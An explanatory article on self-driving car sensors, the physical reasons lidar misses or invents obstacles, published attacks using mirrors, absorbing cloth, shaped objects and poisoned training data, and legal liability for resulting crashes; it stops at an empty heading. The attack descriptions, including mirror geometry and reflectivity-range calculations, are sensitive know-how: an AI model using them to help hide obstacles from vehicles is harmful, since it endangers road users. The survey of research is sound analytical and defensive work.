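# Sensor blind spots in self-driving cars, deliberate exploitation of them, and liability for the crashes that follow

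## How does a self-driving car see the road, and what does the law mean by fault?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates using measurements from sensors on the car. Those sensors have blind spots. Some surfaces, angles and weather conditions make them miss a real obstacle, and others make them detect an obstacle where the road is clear. Security researchers have learned to produce both effects on purpose. A person who did the same on a public road could cause a crash without touching the car. Anyone injured would then have to establish who owes them compensation, which could be the culprit, if found, or one of the businesses that built, ran, owned or insured the car.

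Such cars now drive in ordinary traffic. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles with no human driving, in more than ten large cities.

### From sensor to brake

Driverless cars of this kind carry lidar, cameras and radar. A lidar fires pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, out and back from a surface 30 metres away. The lidar sweeps its pulses across many angles to build a point cloud, which has one three-dimensional point for each usable echo and a gap where none comes back. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that a single unit can capture millions of points a second.

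A camera records a detailed colour image, but the image is flat, so software has to estimate distance from it. Cameras also perform poorly in low light. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, its direction and how fast it is approaching or receding. It works well in fog and rain, but its resolution is coarse. Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping fields of view (Waymo, 2024).

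Software then combines the data, a step that engineers call sensor fusion. It can merge the raw measurements early, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. Or it can find objects in each sensor's data separately and match the results late, pairing a lidar box with a camera box when they overlap by more than a set amount. The design is based on the assumption, as Guesmi and Shafique put it, that under most conditions at least one sensor supplies reliable information.

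The next steps are easiest to follow in a real case. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across its path. The car struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system is long out of date, but most driving stacks (the software between the sensors and the brakes) still go through much the same stages.

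Detection turns raw measurements into objects, each represented as a box with a position and a size, and usually a label and a confidence score. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, and the system labelled her a vehicle.

Tracking links detections of an object over time to establish its history, speed and heading. Because sensors often miss things briefly, tracking software keeps following an object through the occasional frame (one round of sensor data) in which it isn't detected. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, that an attacker who wants to make an obstacle vanish must therefore suppress it in frame after frame. Tracking failed in Tempe for a different reason. The software changed the woman's label from vehicle to unknown object to bicyclist,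 and with each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go next.

That calculation is called prediction, and Uber's software based it partly on the object's label. The software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, but it gave an "unknown" object no destination and treated it as stationary. It never correctly predicted the woman's path.

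Planning picks a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and control turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, Uber's system computed that a collision was imminent, but it was too late to stop. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 40 mph needs about 35 metres to stop, and about 20 metres remained. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. The system would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and Uber relied on the human in the driver's seat to do that.

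The car recorded no sensor fault on that trip. It detected the woman with ample room to stop, and the error arose at a later stage. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), another survey of attacks, describes the general weakness. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early mistake can carry through to the brakes.

An error in one sensor's data can also be corrected before it affects how the car drives. For example, an obstacle that an attacker has erased from the lidar data may still show up on camera. Many published experiments stop at the detection stage, so they don't show whether the attack would change the car's driving. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (working out where the car itself is) that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. The survey also leaves out designs in which some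 developers replace the separate stages with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands, so its findings may not apply to them.

### Was anyone supposed to be watching?

The Tempe car had an operator aboard to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

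The usual vocabulary for dividing the work between human and machine comes from an engineering standards body, in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

- Level 0: the human does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the system handles both at once, and the human must keep watching the road throughout.
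- Level 3: the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving in certain conditions and needs no human to rescue it.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and uses the term "automated driving system" only for Level 3 and up. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the human, whatever the human actually does, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under SAE International's scheme.

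The level of automation matters a great deal when an obstacle is hidden from the sensors. A cover that hides an obstacle from lidar may be plainly visible to a person looking through the windscreen. At Level 2, that person has a duty to watch the road, so their carelessness may explain a crash. In a Level 4 taxi, nobody has that duty, and the passenger is entitled to sleep.

The levels are technical categories, and they affect compensation only when a statute, a contract or a court attaches a consequence to them. Market analysts sometimes treat them as a rule about liability. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), for example, says the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, which is a fair guide to what worries carmakers but not a statement of law. Carmakers are also pulling back from Level 3. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series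 this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. For now, the question of who is liable when no responsible human is at the wheel mainly concerns Level 4 fleets.

### Hiding, inventing and hacking

An attacker can try to cause either of two opposite errors. A hiding attack keeps the car from detecting a real obstacle, which it may then hit. A phantom attack makes the car detect an obstacle that isn't there, which may cause it to stop or swerve suddenly in moving traffic. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) makes the same division and adds attacks that change an object's label, such as stickers that cause software to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

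The methods divide as well. A passive attack only places or alters objects near the road. An active attack sends light or radio signals into a sensor. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, call these indirect and direct attacks. Either method can serve either aim:

| | Passive attack | Active attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiding** | An object whose shape or surface causes detection software to miss it | Laser pulses that mask or overwrite the true echoes |
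| **Phantom** | A cardboard or reflective object that registers as an obstacle | Laser pulses timed to imitate echoes from a car that is not there |

Someone who fires a laser at a passing car has to hit a small moving target at the right time and keep hitting it. A passive attacker can set up an object and leave, but has little control over which car comes along or how its sensors will encounter the object.

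A hacker gets into the car's computers and changes the software or data there. Curran and colleagues describe one such attack on Apollo, an open-source driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu, in which malicious code altered sensor data inside the system and caused emergency braking or a collision. Sensor attacks need no such access, and this changes the legal argument. Somebody who drapes a cloth over a barrier has altered the road but left the car as the manufacturer supplied it. If the car then hits the barrier, its design is open to question in a way it might not be after a hack.

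### Fault, defect and cause

Lawyers use several different ideas where everyday speech has the one word "fault".

Negligence is conduct that falls short of reasonable care and harms someone who was owed that care. A taxi company that sent cars out with dirty sensors might be negligent, and so might a driver who followed too closely. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but some of its findings on the Tempe crash could support a negligence claim. It found that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and that Uber rarely reviewed video of its operators at work, although it could have.

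Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm that its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The defect may be a mistake in making one particular unit, a missing warning, or a design flaw that makes every unit legally unsafe. For a sensor blind spot, the injured person is more likely to allege a design defect. They still have to show that the defect existed, and no legal system treats a product as defective merely because someone got hurt while using it.

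Under both headings the claimant must also prove causation, which usually has two parts. The claimant must first show, as a matter of fact, that the injury would not have happened without the wrong. If the car would have hit the barrier even with a better lidar, the weakness of the lidar did not cause the crash. Second, the link between the wrong and the injury must be close enough for the law to count it. A deliberate attack complicates this second part, because a later crime that nobody could have foreseen may relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. American lawyers call such an event a superseding cause.

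Recourse is the right of whoever compensated the victim to recover the money from another responsible party. An insurer may pay a hospital bill within weeks and then spend years pursuing a carmaker for the amount. "Who pays?" can therefore mean either who compensates the victim first or who bears the loss in the end.

### The hidden-barrier example

In a hypothetical case, roadworks have narrowed a road, and a concrete barrier at the roadside marks where traffic has to shift across. One night an attacker covers the barrier with a material that reflects almost no laser light back to a lidar. A Level 4 taxi approaches at 45 mph with one passenger and nobody in the driver's seat. It does not shift across, and it hits the barrier.

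The passenger breaks a wrist. The driver behind, who has no connection with the attacker, cannot stop in time and hits the taxi, injuring her neck. An accomplice of the attacker, following in a third car, joins the pile-up and claims for an injury that may or may not be real.

The result may depend on whether the taxi's cameras or radar picked up the barrier and whether a careful human driver would have seen it. Both questions are left open.

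Five parties might have to pay for the crash. The attacker is the obvious one to sue because he did the harm on purpose, but the police may never find him, and he may have no money. The manufacturer built the car and its driving system, and claimants would argue that the design is defective if one covered barrier can defeat it. The operator, the company that runs the taxi service, would have to answer for how it maintained, routed and supervised its fleet. The owner is a leasing firm that has never driven the car, but some legal systems hold owners liable simply for having a vehicle on the road. The taxi's insurer may have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the others. It will receive three injury claims from the collision, and the accomplice's will look much like the other two on paper.

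## Why do some materials, angles and conditions hide an obstacle from lidar?

A lidar detects an object only if enough of the lidar's light reflects back to it. The lidar calculates distance by time of flight, multiplying the speed of light by the echo's delay and dividing by two for the round trip. A solid object that returns no usable echo therefore leaves the same empty space in the point cloud as open sky.

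A hidden object still leaves one trace, a gap in the point cloud where it blocks the beams that would have reached the road behind it, as a parked car does. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues call these gaps shadows in *Invisible but Detected*, a study of how attackers could fake them. But wet patches and distant stretches of road leave gaps too, so a car that braked for every gap would often brake unnecessarily.

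### Four ways to lose an echo

A rough, matt surface such as brick scatters laser light in every direction, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle. Absorption is the simplest way to lose that echo. A surface with a reflectivity of 1% scatters only 1% of the light that hits it and absorbs or lets through the rest, so its echo may be too faint to register.

Smooth surfaces cause a different problem, because light leaves them at the same angle at which it arrived. Unless the surface squarely faces the lidar, the pulse reflects away from the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) gives windows, wet roads and glossy bodywork as everyday examples. Sometimes the deflected pulse hits a second object and returns by the same route. The lidar cannot detect that the path was bent, so it plots a point behind the surface, in the pulse's original direction, at the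 total distance from sensor to surface to object. The same mirror can therefore hide one object and make another appear where there is none, and researchers have used mirrors to do both.

Clear glass lets most of the pulse through, so the lidar may record whatever stands behind the pane. The glass reflects a small part of the light like a mirror, so the lidar may detect a pane that faces it but miss one that is slanted. Transmission explains the loss at glass better than total internal reflection, which Kobayashi and colleagues give as the cause. Total internal reflection happens only to light already inside the glass that meets its surface at a shallow enough angle, and light that enters a flat pane from the air passes out of the other side.

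The fourth way an obstacle can hide is by meeting the beam at a grazing angle. A matt surface sends most of its scattered light straight out and less towards the sides, in proportion to the cosine of the angle from the perpendicular (zero degrees is head-on and 90 degrees is edge-on). Muckenhuber, Holzer and Bockaj (2020), in *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities*, tested this rule by tilting an infrared camera in steps from head-on to 80 degrees over matt panels of known reflectivity, and found that the signal fell roughly as the cosine predicts. Metal and glass don't follow the rule, because much of their reflection is mirror-like.

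Lidar hits the road ahead at a grazing angle. If the sensor is two metres up, the beam that lands 50 metres ahead arrives almost 88 degrees from the perpendicular, where the cosine is only 0.04. A concrete barrier that runs alongside the lane presents its long face at a similar angle. The part that cuts across to shift the traffic faces an approaching car more squarely and would normally give a stronger echo.

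### How far away does a dark object appear?

For a matt surface larger than the laser beam, a single relation covers reflectivity, angle and distance:

P = C × ρ × cos θ ÷ R²

P is the power that reaches the detector, ρ is the reflectivity, θ is the angle of incidence and R is the distance. C stands for everything else, including the laser's power, the size of the receiving lens and losses in the optics and air. Kashani, Olsen and colleagues (2015) derive this form from the older radar equation in *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing*.

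The light received falls with the square of distance because scattered light spreads out on its way back, so at twice the distance the lens collects a quarter as much. The outbound trip adds no further loss as long as the whole beam lands on the target. If the target is smaller than the beam, part of the pulse misses it, and the share that misses grows with distance. The light received then falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth. For a pole or a wire, which is narrower than the beam but longer, Muckenhuber and colleagues give the third power. One commercial lidar they tested has a beam about a centimetre wide at the lens and more than 30 centimetres wide at 100 metres, which is wider than many signposts.

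Manufacturers usually quote a lidar's range for a matt target that reflects 10% of the light, according to *Requirements for Automotive LiDAR Systems* (Dai, Wolf and colleagues, 2022). If a sensor can just detect that target at 200 metres, it can detect a surface that reflects 1% only within about 63 metres (200 ÷ √10). The darker surface returns a tenth of the power at any given distance, and the returned power falls with the square of the distance.

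The air also removes light in both directions. In *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, Guo (2025) models the share that survives a one-way trip as e^(−αR), where α measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the beam. For the round trip, this factor applies twice. The ranges below are for the same sensor, first ignoring the atmosphere and then in a hypothetical fog that removes 1% of the light per metre.

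| Surface | No atmospheric loss | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reflective, head-on | 200 m | 85 m |
| 10% reflective, at 60° | 141 m | 70 m |
| 10% reflective, at 80° | 83 m | 50 m |
| 1% reflective, head-on | 63 m | 42 m |
| 1% reflective, at 60° | 45 m | 32 m |

Whether 63 metres is enough to stop depends on the car's speed. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph), begins to brake one second after the first echo and slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 30 metres before the brakes act and needs another 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, or 105 metres in total. With the 10% surface, it has almost twice that distance. With the 1% surface, it has about 33 metres left when braking starts and hits the object at √(900 − 2 × 6 × 33), or about 22 metres per second (50 mph), with more than half of its kinetic energy remaining.

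The taxi in the hidden-barrier example was going slower, at 45 mph. On the same assumptions it needs only 54 metres to stop, so on a clear night it would stop about nine metres short of a barrier with a cover that reflected 1%. In the fog it would hit the barrier at about 27 mph unless it had already slowed for the weather. Range falls only with the square root of reflectivity, so making an object hard to see at a distance is much easier than making it invisible until impact.

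These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they count the first echo as a detection, whereas software usually needs several points before it reports an object. Muckenhuber and colleagues walked a half-metre panel of 10% reflectivity towards that commercial lidar and required at least four points on the panel, a stricter test than a single echo but closer to what a car needs. They could detect the panel only within 30 metres, while the specification sheet listed a range of at least 40 metres.

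### Black to the eye and black to the laser

A surface can reflect light well at one wavelength and poorly at another. People see light from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, whereas most car lidars use near-infrared light at about 905 nanometres and some use 1,550.

The same material can reflect strongly for one lidar and weakly for another that uses a different wavelength. Chlorophyll in leaves, for example, absorbs most visible light but becomes almost transparent beyond 700 nanometres, where the leaf's cell structure reflects strongly. Muckenhuber and colleagues compared 488 spectra of metal, glass, asphalt, wood, plants and other materials from a NASA library. Between 900 and 940 nanometres the average difference in reflectivity was zero, so lidars that work in that range get similar reflections from most materials. Between 940 nanometres and either 660 or 1,560, the difference reached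 60% for some materials, and vegetation was among the most variable.

A black car can be almost as visible to lidar as a white one. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a night-time test on a straight road in Nevada with two cars of the same model, one black and one white. The white car's echoes were about 10% stronger up to 80 metres, but the lidar recorded almost the same number of points on both cars up to 100 metres, because a weaker echo still produces a point if it exceeds the detection threshold. Darkness and moderate range make a black car easier to detect, so the test doesn't show whether the result would hold at 200 metres in sunshine.

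Some dark materials absorb strongly at 905 nanometres, so Jekal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial*, developed particles that look black to people but still reflect a lidar's light. Conversely, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, used absorbing covers to remove roadside features from a lidar scan. A person inspecting a road by eye cannot reliably tell which objects a lidar will miss.

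Rain also changes reflectivity. Kashani and colleagues cite measurements in which moisture cut the reflectivity of brick by 30 to 50%. By the range relation, that shortens the distance at which a lidar can detect the brick by about 16 to 29%. Eye-safety limits allow longer-wavelength lidars to emit more power, but water absorbs light particularly well near 1,500 nanometres, which offsets part of that advantage.

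Very strong echoes also distort lidar measurements. Traffic signs and number plates are retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source instead of scattering it. At close range, such an object can overload the detector, and the lidar may then place it nearer than it is. At long range, the edge of the widened beam can hit a sign while the beam's centre is on something next to it, so the sign appears larger than it is, an effect Kashani and colleagues call blooming.

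### Blind zones beside the car

The car's own body blocks part of a roof lidar's view, and the beams point only so far down. If the lidar sits two metres up and its lowest beam points 20 degrees below the horizontal, that beam meets flat ground 5.5 metres away. Someone lying on the road, about 30 centimetres high, would drop out of view at a little under five metres. Developers cover this zone with short-range sensors around the car, but each of those also has a limited field of view.

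Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, issued a recall over a risk to people lying right beside its cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second might set off without continuing to detect such a person. Zoox said that this could happen only in rare situations and at certain spots next to the car, and that the car was very unlikely to lose track of someone while in motion. The report describes the car losing track of a person it had already detected, so the fault may have been partly in the tracking software.

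### Sun, darkness and smoke

Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but sunlight can interfere with it. Sunlight reflected from the scene enters the receiver along with the echo, and its random fluctuations can look like a faint pulse. In Guo's model, the echo weakens with distance, but the sunlight received from a surface hardly does, because each detector covers a larger patch of a more distant surface, which offsets the weaker light from each part of the patch. Distant objects in bright sun are therefore the hardest to detect.

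The designer must choose how strong a signal has to be to count as an echo. Guo sets the threshold at five times the typical size of the noise. The receiver compares the signal with this threshold 400 times per pulse, and at that setting roughly one pulse in 9,000 would produce a false point. Lowering the threshold to three times the noise would reveal darker objects, but about four pulses in ten would then produce a false point. Making a lidar more sensitive to hidden obstacles therefore also makes it report more obstacles that do not exist, unless its designers improve something else as well.

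Cameras' weakness is nearly the opposite of lidar's, though low sun can wash out their image too. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that US regulators investigated how Tesla's driving software performs in reduced visibility.

Fog, smoke and dust weaken the lidar pulse on its way out and on its way back. They also scatter some of it straight back, and if enough returns, the lidar may plot points in the cloud itself. The car then has less information about what is behind the smoke, and it also has to recognise the smoke as a reason to slow down or keep away.

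On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke obscuring a fire scene that nobody had marked with cones. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, but it recalled the software on all 105 affected cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox left the form's space for the cause blank. The remedy was a software update, which suggests that the sensors supplied enough data for better software to use, but does not establish whether the lidar, the cameras or the interpretation of their data failed that day.

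### Standing water

Lidar detects still water poorly. A beam sent from two metres up meets a flooded road 30 metres ahead at about 86 degrees from the perpendicular, and at that angle the surface reflects most of the light onwards, away from the car. If the reflected light hits a wall and returns by way of the water, the lidar plots a false point below the surface. A flood can therefore appear as a gap in the lidar data or as a hole in the road. Even when the car recognises the water, an ordinary car lidar is ill suited to measuring its depth.

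On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), although Waymo's flood recall is often grouped with sensor failures. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

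The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads and, like Zoox, left the space for the cause blank. By Waymo's account, the car detected the hazard, as Uber's had in Tempe, but responded badly. This matters when identifying the defect, because a better lidar might not have changed the outcome, but a rule to stop for water of unknown depth probably would have.

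Waymo first used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from flooded roads while it worked on a permanent fix. The problem continued after the recall. Waymo issued a software update, but one of its cars later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November 2026, several of its taxis stopped on wet streets in San Francisco, including one in a flooded crosswalk and another in the middle of a road, which told its rider to stay inside. Engadget called the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, and it isn't clear which. If the software stopped them deliberately, it was now making the opposite error, blocking traffic where the earlier cars had driven on. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that on November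 23 the company took its Bay Area taxis off the road before more forecast storms arrived.

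## What happened when researchers hid or faked obstacles with mirrors, cloth and shaped objects?

Since 2019, researchers have carried out passive attacks on lidar with shaped objects, mirrors and cloth that absorbs laser light. The results vary widely with the sensor, the detection software and the distance. Most tests examined only the point cloud or the list of detected objects.

### Shapes that detection software overlooks

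In the earliest of these attacks, the lidar worked normally and recorded points on the object, but the object's shape led the detection software to dismiss them. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed such shapes against an early version of Baidu's Apollo. They simulated laser beams hitting a virtual object and computed how each small change to its surface would alter the software's confidence that an obstacle was there. Then they adjusted the surface step by step until the confidence was too low for Apollo to report an obstacle. They also 3D-printed some of the objects, which misled the same software when it processed data from a lidar on a moving car.

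Calculating an effective shape requires full access to the detection software. When the researchers had that access, the software missed the object 71% of the time, Modas and colleagues report, but success rates were low when the researchers had to find a shape by trial and error. Guesmi and Shafique's survey includes a 2020 attack in which another team put a shaped object on the roof of a car to make detection software miss the whole car. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because a shape tuned to one network may not work on the next version and later attackers found methods that need less knowledge of the software.

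### Mirrors

A mirror redirects the laser pulses, so the attacker does not need to know which detection software the car runs. Yahia and colleagues used ordinary glass mirrors that cost about $60 in total.

To test whether a mirror could hide an obstacle, the researchers parked a car with a 128-beam lidar on its roof in a campus car park. They put a traffic cone four metres in front of the car and a mirror between the two. They tried four mirror angles, ran each one twice and recorded about 100 frames per run. The cone produced a dense cluster of points when there was no mirror, but it vanished from the point cloud in every configuration with one.

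The mirror hid the cone and, unlike an opaque board, did not register as an obstacle itself. It also filled in the gap that a hidden object usually leaves in the point cloud. The beams that hit the mirror reflected onto the flat road and returned by the same route, so they appeared in the point cloud as more flat road. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, therefore marked the cone's position as free space.

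The same equipment can produce a phantom when a pulse reaches a real object by way of the mirror and returns by the same route. The pulse bounces off the mirror twice, once in each direction, and the lidar halves the total path as usual:

measured distance = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to object)

If the mirror is 6 metres from the lidar and the object is 3 metres from the mirror, the pulse travels 18 metres in all. The lidar records half that distance, so the point appears 3 metres behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Pulses that hit other parts of the object produce points in the same way, and together these points form a mirror image of it.

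Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) say the car in these tests was detecting its own reflection, which would explain why the software took the phantom for a car. Their paper, *MirrorGuard*, is a later work on filtering out such phantoms and shares three authors with the mirror study.

Yahia and colleagues first drove a car manually towards the mirrors from about 20 metres away, at 8 km/h (5 mph), using three mirror sizes at three angles. Phantom points appeared in all the trials. The smallest mirrors produced an object that Autoware labelled "unknown", and the largest produced one that it labelled a "car" with 74% confidence.

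They then let Autoware drive at the same speed, with a safety driver on board and the largest mirrors in place. The car braked to a stop for the false obstacle, abruptly when it appeared a few metres ahead and before the turn when it appeared farther off. In one case the car stopped for a false obstacle that the software had labelled only "unknown". Yahia and colleagues write that the car stopped "in every successful attack", which leaves it unclear whether any attempts failed.

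The low speed probably helped the attack. According to equations that Yahia and colleagues fitted to their data, even the largest mirrors produced a phantom over only about three metres of the car's approach. A lidar that scans ten times a second would make about 14 scans in that stretch at 8 km/h but about two at 50 km/h, and two might be too few for tracking software to accept the object as real. This is a rough extrapolation, since all the data came from slow driving.

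### An empty patch that software reads as a car

In an attack called Shadow Hack, Kobayashi and colleagues made a false car appear by placing a flat reflective sheet on the road. The sheet deflects the laser beams that hit it, so the lidar records almost no points there, and some detection software reports a car in the gap. The sheet can look like a puddle to a driver.

The cause lies in the training data. Many detection networks learn from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Germany in which people have marked every car with a box. Kobayashi and colleagues think the labellers were told to mark cars even when something blocked the lidar's view of them, since they could also check camera images. Of the 28,242 labelled cars, 332 had no lidar points at all, and about a tenth had ten or fewer. A network trained on these examples learns that a gap in the lidar points can indicate a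 car if it has the right size and shape.

Whether a network can use that lesson depends on its design. PointPillars, a fast network used in some driving stacks, divides the scene into vertical columns and computes features for each one, so an empty area surrounded by ordinary road can affect its output. PointRCNN first decides which individual points belong to objects, and a gap contains no points to classify. In simulation, the sheet did not fool PointRCNN at any distance.

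Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether KITTI's labels cause the weakness. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on two other datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, whose labels cover only objects with lidar points. When they relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained the network, the attack became much less effective. Because only the labels had changed, this is strong evidence that they cause the weakness. The results therefore apply only to networks trained on KITTI or on data with similar labels, and a carmaker that trains on its own recordings may not have the problem.

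In the simulator, the sheet fooled PointPillars in nearly every frame at distances from 11 to 21 metres. The software was using its default setting, which accepts a detection with a confidence score as low as 0.1. For the physical test, the researchers laid a real sheet on a road and recorded 50 frames with a fixed 64-beam lidar at each of five distances. The share of frames with a false car was:

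| Detection network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The percentages count frames, and all 50 frames at a given distance came from nearly the same view. A figure of 100% therefore means one arrangement fooled the software consistently, which is weaker evidence than 50 separate successes. An approaching car would also pass through the distances at which the false car disappears again. Raindrops spoil the sheet's reflection, wind can move the sheet, and vehicles that drive over it can bend it.

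In a further simulation, Kobayashi and colleagues added a camera. The camera software detected nothing on the sheet, but the combined system counted an object whenever either sensor reported one, so it still reported the false car. Requiring both sensors to agree would have eliminated the false car, but the system would then have ignored any real obstacle that only one sensor detected. The researchers' remedy, BBValidator, discards any detected box that contains too few points.

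### Hiding landmarks instead of obstacles

A car can detect every obstacle correctly and still drive into one if it miscalculates its own position. To work out where it is, it can compare its latest lidar scan with an earlier scan or a stored map and find the movement that best lines up the two. In mathematical terms, many systems look for the rotation R and the shift t that make this sum as small as possible:

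Σ wᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a point in one scan, qᵢ is the matching point in the other, and wᵢ is the software's confidence in the match. Distinctive features, such as the corner of a structure, tend to get a high wᵢ. In DisorientLiDAR, Lao and colleagues identified the features that contributed most and hid them, so the software had to line up the scans using poorer matches.

They first deleted the chosen areas digitally from KITTI recordings and counted how often three neural networks could align a pair of scans to within 0.3 metres and half a degree. Under the strongest attacks, the success rate fell from 94% to 79% for GeoTransformer, the most accurate network, from 73% to 57% for D3Feat and from 66% to 53% for HRegNet. Deleting areas at random generally lowered the success rates less.

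Autoware was affected less. It aligns scans statistically, starting from a position supplied by GPS and motion sensors. When Lao and colleagues digitally removed six areas at a crossroads from its lidar data, the position error reached 0.28 metres and then 0.5 metres. The car's calculated path returned to normal, with help from GPS, after it left the area. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so an error of half a metre would still leave it 0.25 metres inside the line.

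For the physical test, the researchers covered roadside objects with cloth that absorbs infrared light and drove past with a 16-beam lidar, assuming that GPS was unavailable. GeoTransformer's error for one pair of scans rose from 0.13 metres to 5.95 metres, more than the width of a lane. However, the researchers had chosen the location because it was vulnerable, and the software was not steering the car, as they calculated the positions afterwards from recorded scans.

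The choice of lidar may also have mattered. Kobayashi and colleagues had also tried absorbing cloth, laid flat on the road. It removed 99.5% of the points on average with the same 16-beam model, but less than 10% at most distances with three other lidars. They suggest that the cloth absorbed too little light because the pulses hit it at a shallow angle, and that it still worked against the 16-beam model because that lidar has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. The cloth in DisorientLiDAR faced the car more squarely, so it may have absorbed more light and might work against other lidars too. Lao and colleagues conclude that the weakness exists across lidar types, but their evidence for the 64-beam and 128-beam sensors comes from digital deletion, which assumes that the cloth hides everything behind it. In the hidden-barrier example, the attacker's cover might defeat one taxi's lidar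 and have little effect on another's.

Another practical drawback of the cloth is that it is plainly visible on camera. Lao and colleagues add that covering a few areas often fails against a network such as GeoTransformer, and covering many would attract attention.

Mirrors can also mislead localization, the car's estimate of its own position. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a motorised mirror to add false points that shift this estimate. The attack still counts as passive because the mirror moves but sends no signal of its own. In real-world tests, it caused errors of up to 6.03 metres on a modern lidar with protection against interference. That protection is designed to reject pulses from an outside laser, but a mirror returns the lidar's own pulses. Newer sensor hardware did not prevent the attack, and in that respect the result is more worrying than the cloth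 test.

### Altering the training data

Shadow Hack exploits a flaw already in the training data. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) considered an attacker who adds one. They added a cluster of points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%) and left all the labels correct. A network trained on these frames learns to associate the cluster with cars. The attacker could later fit a pedestrian or a bicycle with an object that produces the same cluster, so that the software reports a car.

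Against PointPillars, the designed cluster worked for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, an average of 73%, in tests on 100 of each. When the network was trained on a random cluster of the same size instead, the success rate was 42%. With the random cluster, the software also failed to recognise any of the pedestrians or cyclists, so careful design mainly changed what the software reported in their place. On a second network, SECOND, the random cluster produced more false cars than the designed one at a low confidence threshold and fewer at a higher threshold.

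Mirage is much further from working on a real road than the mirror and cloth attacks, because Parsons and Li inserted the points into KITTI files and built no physical object. They added 1,000 points at every distance, but a real object returns fewer points the farther away it is, since fewer beams hit it. An attacker would also have to get the altered scenes into a developer's data, for example by leaving objects where data-collection cars will pass. If this worked, the software would be flawed before the car was sold, so it would be harder to describe the attack as something that happened only on the road.

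### From missing points to a crash

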